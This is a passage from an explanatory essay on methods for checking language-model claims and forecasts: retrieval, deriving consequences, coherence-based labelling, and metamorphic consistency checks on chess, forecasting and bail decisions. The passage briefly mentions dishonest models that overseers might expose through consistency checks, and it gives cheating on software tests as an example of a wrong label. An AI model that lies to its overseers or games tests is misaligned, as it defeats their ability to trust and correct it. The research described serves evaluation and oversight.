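Most of these methods restate the claim or split it into parts without deriving anything new from it. Suppose a model had learned from the *Lancet* paper that five Australian hospitals had admitted 609 covid-19 patients by mid-April 2020. Self-consistency would have the model generate the number again, and a verification chain would probably include a question about how many patients those hospitals had admitted. The model could answer 609 every time. Neither method would necessarily include the question that exposed the error, which was how many people had been in hospital with covid-19 across Australia. A model might even be able to give that national figure and never compare it with the 609, unless it had to derive new statements from its claim.

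Retrieval adds an outside record, which the model finds in a set of documents or on the web. This record can supply facts that the model never learned, which questioning cannot bring out. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 extra versions of each passage with a reference text about the person, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that PerplexityAI, which searched for its facts, wrote less accurate biographies overall than their best verification chain but did better on very rare facts.

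*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) combined retrieval with verification. GPT-5.4 first answered 160 heart disease questions from memory. The system then split each answer into separate claims, found up to five relevant passages for each claim about the guidelines, had GPT-4.1 mini judge whether the passages refuted the claim, and rewrote the refuted claims. The researchers chose recent European guidelines because a model's knowledge of them is often out of date, and a model that has learned an old treatment threshold can repeat it consistently.

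Genuine errors in the final answers fell to 1.7%, roughly a tenth of the original level. But checking against documents produced errors of its own. The researchers reviewed all 606 claims that the verifier had marked as refuted on its first pass:

| What was wrong | Share of flagged claims |
|---|---|
| The claim was false | 47% |
| The verifier had made a mistake | 39% |
| The claim matched another source or another version of the guideline | 14% |

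A flag from the verifier was therefore slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Rewriting sometimes made a correct claim false, and this caused 35% of the genuine errors left in the final answers. One run of the system caught only 36 to 41% of the known errors, but three runs together caught 71 to 80%. An expert who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts estimated that 3.2% of such claims were wrong, so the final answers may contain more errors than the 1.7% figure suggests.

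*SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that search for evidence, notes that these systems cannot correct a claim if the truth is missing from the documents they search. It also warns that a model required to cite sources may attach an irrelevant passage to a claim, which makes an unsupported statement look as if someone had checked it.

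## Having a model derive consequences and test them

Restating a claim may not reveal the consequence that refutes it, such as the national total implied by the 609 Australian patients. Several methods therefore have the model derive consequences itself. This can fail in three ways. The model may produce a statement that does not follow from the claim, such as that Australia must have had at least 609 deaths. It may list a dozen valid consequences but omit the national total. Or it may derive the national total correctly but wrongly accept that Australia had that many patients.

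### Consequences that the model judges itself

Maieutic prompting, an early version of the idea, is named after Socrates's way of questioning people. In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 explain why a statement was true and also why it was false. For the statement that Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars, the explanation for "false" might be that Kirk is a character in Star Trek. The method then asks the model whether each explanation is true and whether its negation is true. If the model answers yes to both, the explanation is treated as unreliable, and the model has to explain why that explanation is true and why it is false. Finally, a separate program chooses the true and false labels that best fit the model's answers and the logical links between them. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things, the method was 85% accurate,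 compared with 71% for self-consistency.

Maieutic prompting repeats this work for every question. Deductive Closure Training, which Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of that name, uses the results to change the model:

1. The model writes a claim, or the researchers supply one.
2. It lists statements that the claim implies and statements that contradict it.
3. It gives each statement a probability of being true.
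4. A program finds the most probable set of labels that is consistent. If the claim is true, every implication must be true and every contradiction false. If the claim is false, the other statements can be either.
5. The researchers train the model on the labelled statements.

The table applies this to the hospital figure, with invented probabilities.

| Statement | Model's probability | Labels if the claim is true | Most probable labels if it is false |
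|---|---|---|---|
| Claim: five Australian hospitals had admitted 609 covid-19 patients by 14 April 2020 | 0.70 | True | False |
| Implication: Australia had admitted at least 609 | 0.20 | True | False |
| Implication: Australia had admitted at least one | 0.95 | True | True |
| Contradiction: Australia had admitted fewer than 400 | 0.75 | False | True |

The program multiplies the probabilities of the labels in each column, using one minus the model's figure wherever the label is "false":

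- If the claim is true: 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.033
- If the claim is false: 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.171

The second set is about five times as probable, so the program labels the claim false, even though the model gave it a 70% chance of being true when given the claim alone.

That ratio exaggerates the evidence because the statements about 609 and 400 patients draw on nearly the same information, which the multiplication counts twice. Without the contradiction, the second set is only 1.7 times as probable. The implication that Australia had admitted at least one patient makes no difference, because it contributes 0.95 to both products. Under this scoring rule, a claim's consequences can never support it, and those the model rejects count against it.

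Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B, a small open model. Its accuracy on CREAK rose from 71.7% to 83.5% after training on claims and consequences it had written itself. Without the consistency step, it reached only 77.5%. Training on the original claims alone, with no derived consequences, gave 80.0%, and the difference between this and the full method could be chance. In a test of coherence, the untrained model called both statements true in 34% of pairs such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". The full method cut this to 19% and the original claims alone cut it to 20%, a difference that could also be chance.

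The paper also proves that a simplified version must help under certain conditions. If 80% of the answers the model starts from are right, the proof requires that seeing a right one raises the model's chance of answering a related question correctly by a factor of more than 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, on average. An increase from 40% to just over 50% would be enough. If only 30% of the starting answers are right, the factor must exceed about 3.3. The condition is therefore hardest to meet on the subjects where the model is most often wrong.

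### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, label a whole set of statements at once, without any human answers. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for the labels with the highest score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, as a sum of log probabilities, and α sets its weight. An example of a contradiction is two different answers to the same maths problem both being labelled correct. The search usually starts with eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time, fixing contradictions as it goes and mostly keeping changes that raise the score.

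A set of labels can be free of contradictions and still be wrong. Someone could consistently say that honesty is more harmless than lying and that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code. But a model given the first label is unlikely to predict the second, because no ordinary idea of harmlessness fits both.

The researchers trained Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with the same models trained on other labels.

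| Task | Accuracy with the method's labels | Accuracy with comparison labels | Source of comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | Answer key |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | Answer key |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | Human annotators |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | Answer key |

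People got only about 60% right on the last task, so their labels would have been a poor guide. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. It scored about the same on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, but better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

The method failed when the researchers decided that the better of two poems was whichever mentioned the sun. The model had no way to infer this preference from the poems, and its labels were no better than chance. Leaving out the check for contradictions made the results on misconceptions only moderately worse. On the helpfulness task, however, the search then nearly always gave every example the same label, which made the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

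*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for the successes, in which the most coherent labels are those that the pretrained model can describe most briefly. Whether these are also the true labels depends on what the model has learned. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several related methods, including one that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy, on data where something other than truth stood out. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, nearly all of them sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Such labels can be highly coherent. Canavan and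 colleagues point out that the failure could also go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the correct labels for comparison.

### Testing the consequences on data

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that checks consequences against outside data. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute their theories, but it tries to refute the opposite of the claim. If the claim is that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein, POPPER derives what the data should look like if the gene had no such effect.

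One agent proposes a test after seeing only the names and descriptions of the available data tables. A second model discards tests that have too little bearing on the claim. Another agent writes and runs the analysis, which yields a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no effect. The system converts each p-value into a factor of 0.5 ÷ √p and multiplies the factors. With a false-positive limit of 10%, it accepts the claim once the product reaches 10. These were the tests for ZAP70:

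| What the test compared | p-value | Factor | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding between ZAP70's protein and proteins of the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Activity of ZAP70 and of the pathway's genes in different tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Variants that alter ZAP70's activity, and the pathway's activity in immune cells | No result | – | – |
| Rare variants in ZAP70 and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

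The final product is half of what the three completed tests would give, so the system seems to have counted the missing result as a factor of 0.5.

If the gene has no effect, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the average factor is 1. The product then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. The gambler has at most a 10% chance of reaching $10, no matter when they stop. The agents can therefore look at each result before deciding whether to run another test.

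Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the data so that no real effect remained. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, POPPER wrongly accepted 8 to 10% of claims across three sets of hypotheses, and correctly accepted 58 to 64% of the true ones. Without the model that screens out irrelevant tests, false positives rose to between 13 and 34%. On the interleukin-2 set, the rates were 8.2% and 58%, which gives acceptance a likelihood ratio of about 7. Acceptance would therefore raise a claim's probability from 50% to 88%. Non-acceptance would lower it from 50% only to 31%, because POPPER misses many true claims.

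Nine computational biologists did the same task and had similar rates, but took nearly ten times as long. Nine people are too few to show that the system is as good as experts, though it was clearly faster.

The 10% limit holds only if each prediction follows from the assumption of no effect, and the second test for ZAP70 shows how this can fail. Two genes that are both active in immune cells will tend to rise and fall together across tissues, even if neither regulates the other. An accurate p-value may therefore be only weak evidence of regulation. Shuffling the data probably destroys indirect associations like this one along with the real effects, so the rate of false positives may be higher on real data than on shuffled data.

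### Listing the doubts before looking

Agents that use software on someone's behalf can check their actions in a similar way. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, give the example of a request to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. An agent can confirm the amount and the guest list and still charge someone who cancelled by message. Their method, BlackSwan, requires three steps before any action that changes something:

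1. The agent predicts what the action will achieve.
2. It lists specific ways in which the prediction could fail, such as a guest not having come.
3. It looks for evidence on every item, without changing anything. If it confirms even one, it withholds the action and drafts another.

The model has to finish the list before it searches, for the same reason that epidemiologists should fix a prediction before they open the registry. A model that writes questions while it searches tends to choose ones it can easily settle, and what it has already found influences the next question. A fixed list also prevents it from dropping an awkward question unnoticed.

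An experiment separated the effect of the order from the effect of looking for faults. The researchers ran Qwen3.5-27B, without extended reasoning, on the harder tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. The table shows the share of tasks the model completed.

| What the agent asks | List fixed before the search | Questions raised during the search |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
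| What must be true for it to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for faults made no real difference unless the agent had settled on its list first. With extended reasoning, the full BlackSwan method completed 84.7% of the tasks, compared with 58.4% for the same agent without checks and 69.8% for the best rival. However, on three of the four models tested, it cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much as running the agent without checks.

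### Invalid, missing and misjudged consequences

**Invalid consequences.** Akyürek and colleagues examined 100 of the implications and contradictions that their model generated from true claims, and found 74 valid. In another experiment, they gave the model invented facts, including that the basketball player Chauncey Billups is associated with pesäpallo, a Finnish sport. It generated the implication that Billups was born in Finland. Only 30% of the implications strictly followed from the invented facts, though 78% were plausible.

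Treating a plausible consequence as certain can make the scoring rule reject a true claim. Suppose the model gives a true claim a probability of 70% and then generates one false "implication". If it gives that statement a probability below 30%, the most probable consistent set includes the claim being false. A likelihood ratio would avoid this because it allows for the chance that a true claim lacks the consequence.

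To filter out invalid consequences, the model can check each one again. This raised the valid share from 74% to 82%, but it kept only 27 of the 74 valid consequences and removed far more valid ones than invalid.

Prompting the model to list related facts before deriving anything has the opposite effect. When the model had ten invented facts to learn, this prompt raised its accuracy on questions about their consequences from 20% to 42% but lowered the share of plausible implications from 78% to 69%. For the hospital figure, the related fact would be the national count.

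A list of passed checks does not show which consequences the model failed to derive. BlackSwan has the same weakness, because it examines the actions an agent proposes and cannot directly examine one the agent left out. The agent's most common error was failing to make a necessary change, which happened 16 times per 100 tasks.

When Huang and colleagues sorted POPPER's failures by cause, they found that 36% came from misreading p-values, 28% from ineffective tests, 17% from tests that did not follow from the hypothesis, and 9% from carrying out the test incorrectly. Outside data therefore do not prevent misjudgement, because a model still has to analyse the data and interpret the result. But other people can rerun an analysis and find the mistake, which they cannot do with a probability that the model produced from memory.

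### How well models estimate sizes

A derived consequence is often useful only with an estimate of how large it should be. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 529 Fermi questions to 15 open models. Depending on the model, 12 to 34% of answers were within a factor of about three of the truth, and 30 to 63% were off by a factor of more than 100. The models overestimated quantities below about two million and underestimated larger ones.

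Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced its error by only 1.7% in the typical case. If the errors had been independent and centred on the truth, averaging would have reduced the error by at least 74%. A model's repeated estimates missed in the same direction, and different models also tended to miss in the same direction on the same questions. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6%, but no mixture beat the best single model.

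In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for statistics unlikely to appear in any training text, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The models' estimates were about as good as an average of five cases drawn from the data, though this varied a good deal by subject. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the five-case average 74% of the time on health statistics but only 37% of the time on salaries.

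Models also understate their uncertainty. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked models for ranges that should contain the answer to a Fermi question 99% of the time. On average, the ranges contained it 65% of the time. Asking for more confidence barely widened the ranges. GPT-4o mini's contained the answer 63% of the time when the target was 90%, and 64% when the target was 99%.

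If a model's 99% range is too narrow, using it to test a claim can lower the claim's probability too much. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 50%, and the recorded figure falls outside the range, which would happen 90% of the time if the claim were false. If the range misses only 1% of the time when the claim is true, the claim's probability falls to 1%. But if the range misses 35% of the time when the claim is true, the probability should fall only to 28%.

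Epstein and colleagues measured how far the ranges missed on questions with known answers and widened all the ranges accordingly, which brought coverage to about 99%. The correction works only if the new questions resemble those used to measure the misses.

These three benchmarks tested small or older models, and the leading models of late 2026 may estimate better, especially if they can look up some of the factors. Overconfidence also occurs outside Fermi questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models on various reasoning tasks and found them overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest.

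### Sound conclusions that mislead

Some fact-checking systems use a language model to translate sentences into formal logic, then accept any claim that follows from verified facts. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, object that such a claim can still mislead. Suppose the only verified fact is that tariffs for France will go up 10%. It follows that tariffs will go up 10% for either France or some other European countries. A reader would think that other countries might be affected, which the verified fact does not support. It also follows that tariffs for France will go up if interest rates do not fall, and most readers would take this to mean that a fall in rates would prevent the increase.

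One proposal is for a language model to list what readers are likely to infer from a claim. The system would then check each inference and score the claim by the share it can verify.

The objection is correct about claims that pass a logical check, but it does not weaken a refutation, which holds however readers understand the claim. The objection matters more to a newspaper's fact-checker, who cares what readers will believe, than to an overseer who wants to know whether a model's answer is true.

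The proposed score also has problems. If a model lists nine harmless inferences and one seriously false one, the claim scores 90%. The system would also count an inference against the claim whenever the record doesn't support it, but a record that doesn't mention other countries' tariffs is no evidence that they will stay the same. Chan and colleagues report no experiment, so it is unclear how often real claims mislead in this way or how many of them the method would catch.

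They also warn that training models to follow formal logic could make them worse at predicting what people will infer. Deductive Closure Training trains a model to be logically consistent, but its evaluation did not test for this effect. A fact-checking system could avoid the conflict by using one model to derive what follows from a claim and another to predict what readers will infer from it.

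## Testing a model whose answers nobody can grade

Researchers could measure how well the methods above work because they had correct answers, or data that stood in for them. For some questions, nobody has either. The best chess programs play far better than any human, so people cannot reliably judge a program's assessment of a single position, though they can see which program won a game. Nobody can grade a forecast for 2040 yet. Judges disagree about who should get bail, and if a suspect stays in jail, nobody finds out whether they would have committed a crime if released.

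In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed consistency checks for questions where nobody can grade a model's answers, and tried them on chess, forecasting and legal decisions.

Even a model far better than its evaluators may not need this kind of test. If it writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a program can check every step, however difficult the mathematics is. People then only have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

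### Rules that the true answers must obey

Each rule in the framework has two parts. P is a relation between questions, and Q is a relation between answers. If the questions stand in relation P, the true answers must stand in relation Q. A model *f* is consistent if its own answers always do the same:

if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds, then Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …) holds

For example, a football team cannot win the World Cup without getting through the group stage, so its chance of winning cannot be higher than its chance of getting through. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of getting through, at least one of the two figures is wrong. This is the strict form of the argument, applied to the claim that both figures are right. It does not show whether the model overestimated Argentina's chance of winning or underestimated its chance of getting through the group stage.

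The size of a violation sets a minimum for the error. If two answers should be equal but differ by 30 percentage points, at least one of them must be 15 points or more from the truth, because no number is less than 15 points from both. By the same reasoning, one of the Argentina forecasts is off by at least five points.

Software engineers have used the same idea for decades. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed it in 1998 under the name metamorphic testing, and Meta, NASA and Google have all used it. Suppose a program calculates sines to 100 digits. A tester may have no independent way to find the hundredth digit of sin 1.234. But sin x always equals sin(π − x), so the program must give the same digits for 1.234 and π − 1.234. The tester can apply this relation to millions of angles without knowing the sine of any of them, although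 a program that returned zero for every angle would also pass.

Fluri and colleagues describe their framework as a form of metamorphic testing. Testers usually use this method when correct answers are hard to obtain, but the framework is meant for questions whose answers are beyond human knowledge.

### Chess engines

The main chess experiment used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays at a superhuman level. It rates each position from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to 1, a certain win. The ratings should obey four rules:

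- **Forced move:** If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the assessment.
- **Recommended move:** Playing the move that the engine considers best should not change it much either.
- **Board transformation:** If there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference.
- **Mirrored position:** If White and Black swap set-ups, the player who now has the old position should have the old rating.

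The researchers tested the board transformations on 200,000 randomly generated positions, and each of the other rules on 400,000 positions from master-level games. The table shows how often two ratings that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Rule | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
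| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| Mirrored position | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 0% |

Small differences are not very informative, especially for recommended moves, because a rating should drift slightly as the game nears its end and less remains uncertain. Large differences are clear errors. They are rare, but 0.09% of 200,000 positions is about 180. A wrong rating can lead to a bad move, though it does not always, since the engine only has to rank the best move first. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After Black played Leela's recommended move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move gave White an opportunity for checkmate.

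When the researchers let Leela search eight times as many positions before rating a recommended move, it became more consistent, but failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the difference. Differences above 0.1 fell from 2.6% of cases to 0.5%. If that trend continued, making them a hundred times rarer would take more than 300 times as much search.

The researchers also searched for failures with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random boards, keeps those with the largest discrepancies, and swaps and alters their pieces to produce new boards. For a version of Leela that searched 1,600 positions, it found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. In 50,000 boards, it found about 45 differences above 0.75, while random sampling found about 5. It found fewer differences above 0.05, but an overseer would usually accept that to find more of the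 serious errors.

Playing strength is a poor measure of consistency. The researchers adjusted two versions of another engine, Stockfish, until each played about as well as Leela. The version with a neural network had differences above 0.5 on 1.8% of the board transformations, compared with 0.4% for the older version with handwritten rules. The older version had to search many more positions to play at that level. When the researchers cut its search to match the other version's, its figure rose to 6.9%, so the extra search probably explains its greater consistency.

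### Forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

For forecasting, Fluri and colleagues wrote or collected 380 sets of related questions about the future and gave them to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They asked each question several times and took the median answer. They scored each set from 0 to 1 and counted any score above 0.2 as a strong violation.

| Rule | What must hold | Sets | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
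|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event will and will not happen add up to 100% | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording a question does not change the answer | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts for later years move only in the possible direction | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(B) × P(A if B) | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The monotonicity questions included the men's 100-metre record in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The record can only stay the same or get faster, so if a model forecasts a slower time for a later year, at least one of its forecasts must be wrong. Bayes' rule, P(A|B)P(B) = P(B|A)P(A), holds because both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen.

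GPT-4 was much more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo except on Bayes' rule. The researchers took this as a sign that complex checks could keep exposing errors as models improve. But the scoring explains part of the contrast between Bayes' rule and the other checks. For negation, a strong violation means the two probabilities add up to less than 80% or more than 120%. For Bayes' rule, the researchers used the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of just 0.04 counted as a strong violation.

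Suppose a model gives A and B a 50% chance each, and gives B a 60% chance if A happens and A a 70% chance if B happens. The two sides are 0.30 and 0.35, which counts as a strong violation. Lowering the 70% to 60% would make all four answers consistent, but an error of the same ten points on a negation pair would not count as a strong violation. The 58.8% figure therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 was five times worse with conditional probabilities than with negations.

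Random variation could explain only a small part of the failures. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo the same question four times, the answers differed by more than 0.2 in 6% of cases, compared with about 31% when they reworded the question. Repeating the question, as self-consistency does, would have missed most of these contradictions.

### Improving one rule at a time

The researchers then tried to make the models more consistent by changing the prompt. One version told the model to write out the opposite question and answer both together, and another told it to restate the question in a short standard form and answer that. The table shows GPT-4's strong violations.

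| Prompt | Negation | Paraphrasing | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| Consider the opposite question | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| Restate the question first | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |

The first prompt fixed most of the negation errors, but violations of the other two rules rose, though by only five cases each, which could be chance. The second prompt did not help even with the rule it was meant for. With GPT-3.5-turbo, both prompts reduced violations of Bayes' rule but increased violations of the paraphrasing rule.

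Developers can only train a model on rules they have thought of. If improvement on one rule doesn't carry over to others, a good score on that rule is weak evidence that the model is consistent in general. Prompting is only a rough substitute for training, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would generalise better. But it is a good reason to reserve some rules for testing.

### Legal decisions

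The bail experiment used records of 1,560 criminal suspects, collected by the news organisation ProPublica. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether each suspect should get bail. The researchers then altered each record in ten ways. Five made it worse, such as adding a previous conviction, and five made it better, such as reducing a felony to a misdemeanour. A worse record should never help a suspect get bail, and researchers can check for this without knowing the right decision.

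In 78 cases, or 5%, the model's decision moved in the wrong direction for at least one altered record. Only ten of these were reversals between yes and no, and the rest involved the answer "undecided". The low rate is not strong evidence that the decisions were good. The researchers suggest that the model could apply a simple rule because each record had only a few features, and a model that refused bail to everyone would have had no violations.

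They asked whether to grant bail because an extra crime is never a reason to grant it. In earlier studies, the question was whether a suspect would reoffend. Beyond some point, an extra crime could conceivably make reoffending less likely, so an answer that looked like a violation might have been correct.

Another experiment used a smaller model trained to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation in a case. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the model's prediction, and only when the original prediction was close to 50%. Rewording the fact to which the model gave the most weight, according to its internal calculations, flipped half of its predictions of no violation and 7% of its predictions of a violation. As with chess, targeted testing exposed many more failures than random testing did.

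### Forecasters that match the best people

These forecasting results are out of date. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues chose forecasting because nobody yet knew the answers, and they thought language models probably forecast worse than people. AI systems now match or beat strong human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark ForecastBench, concluded in July 2026 that AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

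In a separate comparison on the same platform, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Scored individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

The simplest rules probably catch fewer errors than they used to. The forecaster Robert de Neufville writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI forecasters now understand that probabilities add up to 100%. A year earlier, he had doubted that language models could compete with the best human forecasters. His claim is an impression, not a test result, but even GPT-4 usually followed the negation rule.

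Conditional questions may still be harder for AI systems than ordinary ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. Bayes' rule uses such questions, so it may remain one of the more useful checks.

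A forecaster's record on questions that resolve within months is better evidence of accuracy than any consistency check, but that record may not carry over to questions about the distant future, which nobody can grade in time. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander tested an AI forecaster on a new project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. The outcome will not be known until 2040, so Alexander compared the forecast with those of another AI and a human. The AIs gave 7% and 8.8%, and the human gave 5 to 10%.

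That agreement is reassuring only if the three AIs did not all make the same mistake. Asking each AI for the chance of success by 2035 could also test its consistency, since that chance cannot be higher than the chance by 2040. This test would not show whether 7% is about right.

Some questions will never have an observable answer. If a government changes a policy and the economy shrinks, nobody can rerun the year without the change. Alexander describes an attempt to solve this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. They can then check causal forecasts against the result, though only in a world much simpler than the real one.

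### Newer uses

Researchers have applied metamorphic testing to language models on a much larger scale since 2023. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on three models, using 36 relations. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical relation for models that judge whether a text is positive or negative: replacing a word with a synonym that keeps the sentiment should not change the verdict. *LLMORPH* (2026) presents a tool that automates such tests.

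Most people can judge whether a film review is positive, so these tests mainly save the work of labelling examples by hand. They do not show how well the method works on a model that knows more than its evaluators. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) is the closest successor to the 2023 forecasting experiment. It replaces the separate scores for each rule with scores that apply to every rule, including one based on betting.

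### Passes and rare failures

A model can pass every consistency check and still be wrong, although a violation does prove an error. A forecaster that answered 50% to every yes/no question would satisfy the negation, paraphrasing and Bayes rules perfectly but be useless. Fluri and colleagues add that a model could be robustly consistent and still be unsafe in other ways. They hope the checks could help expose dishonest models, assuming that lying consistently is harder than telling the truth.

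Even consistency is hard to establish, because testers can only try a small share of the possible questions. If a failure occurs in one case in N, testers need about 3N random cases for a 95% chance of seeing it. A failure rate of 0.01% therefore requires 30,000 cases, and one in a million requires three million. Leela's mirrored positions produced no difference above 0.75 in 400,000 tries, so such failures probably occur in fewer than about one in 133,000 positions of the same kind. The rate could be higher for unusual positions or ones that an opponent has chosen to exploit a weakness.

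Deliberate searches need fewer tests, but each test still takes computing time. The chess experiments took 73.5 days on a single graphics processor. As models improve, their remaining inconsistencies may become so rare that only a deliberate search can find them, and nobody knows whether such a search would find the important ones efficiently.

### Pairs that are not equivalent

A violation proves an error only if the questions stand in relation P. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate paraphrases and removed bad ones by hand, but they accept that some may remain. One of their examples seems to be a bad paraphrase. The original question asks whether armed conflict between the United States and China will cause at least 100 deaths before 2050, and the paraphrase asks about at least 100 "casualties". Casualties usually include the wounded, so the second event is more likely than the first.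 A model that gave different answers for this reason would be right, but the check would count the difference as an error.

Faulty pairs matter more as models improve, because real violations become rarer and false alarms make up a larger share of the total. False answers distort surveys of rare events in the same way. Suppose 1% of pairs are faulty and each produces a false alarm. If a model really violates the rule on 12% of pairs, about one alarm in 13 is false. If a better model violates it on only 0.5%, two-thirds of the alarms are false, and somebody has to review each one.

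When a model writes its own tests, the tests can make it look more consistent than it is, because it may handle questions in its own style unusually well.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

The framework also assumes that a question has the same true answer regardless of the model's answer. This assumption fails when people act on a forecast. Suppose a trusted model's published forecast gives a bank a 5% chance of collapsing this month. Depositors stay calm, and the true chance is 5%. If the forecast had been 90%, depositors would have rushed to withdraw their money, and the true chance might have been 90%.

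Both forecasts would be accurate once published, although they contradict each other. If an overseer asked two copies of the model and got 5% from one and 90% from the other, the overseer could not conclude that either copy had misjudged the bank. Fluri and colleagues call such forecasts fixed points, and acknowledge that their checks don't account for questions with more than one fixed point.

The checks can affect the outcome the model is predicting. If overseers reject a recommendation whenever the model's answers conflict, they may never get to test its forecast of what would happen if they followed that recommendation. The model may also have to predict whether its answers will pass the checks. The problem is smallest for questions about things people cannot influence, such as when the next large earthquake will strike, and largest for the important decisions on which overseers most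 want a model's advice.

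## Scoring forecasts for consistency, and what the score predicts

The 2023 forecasting experiment scored each rule on its own scale, but betting provides a common one. A forecaster whose probabilities contradict each other can lose money to a bettor no matter what happens, and the size of that guaranteed loss measures how badly the probabilities conflict.

### De Finetti's theorem

A forecaster's probabilities can be treated as prices at which it must buy and sell tickets. Each ticket pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a 40% forecast sets the price at 40 cents. Probabilities are coherent if they could all come from a single way of dividing 100% among the possible outcomes. In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent exactly when no set of bets at those prices guarantees a profit against the forecaster.

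If the probabilities are coherent, every ticket costs what it would pay on average, so any combination of bets breaks even on average and cannot win in every outcome. That is the easy half of the theorem. The other half is that if the probabilities are not coherent, some combination of bets wins in every outcome, and a computer can find the most profitable one.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied the theorem to forecasts of share prices (a Dutch book is a set of bets that wins for certain). They showed language models a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges, measured in standard deviations. One set of answers included these three:

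| Range of the next day's return | Probability |
|---|---|
| From −1 to 0 | 0.4000 |
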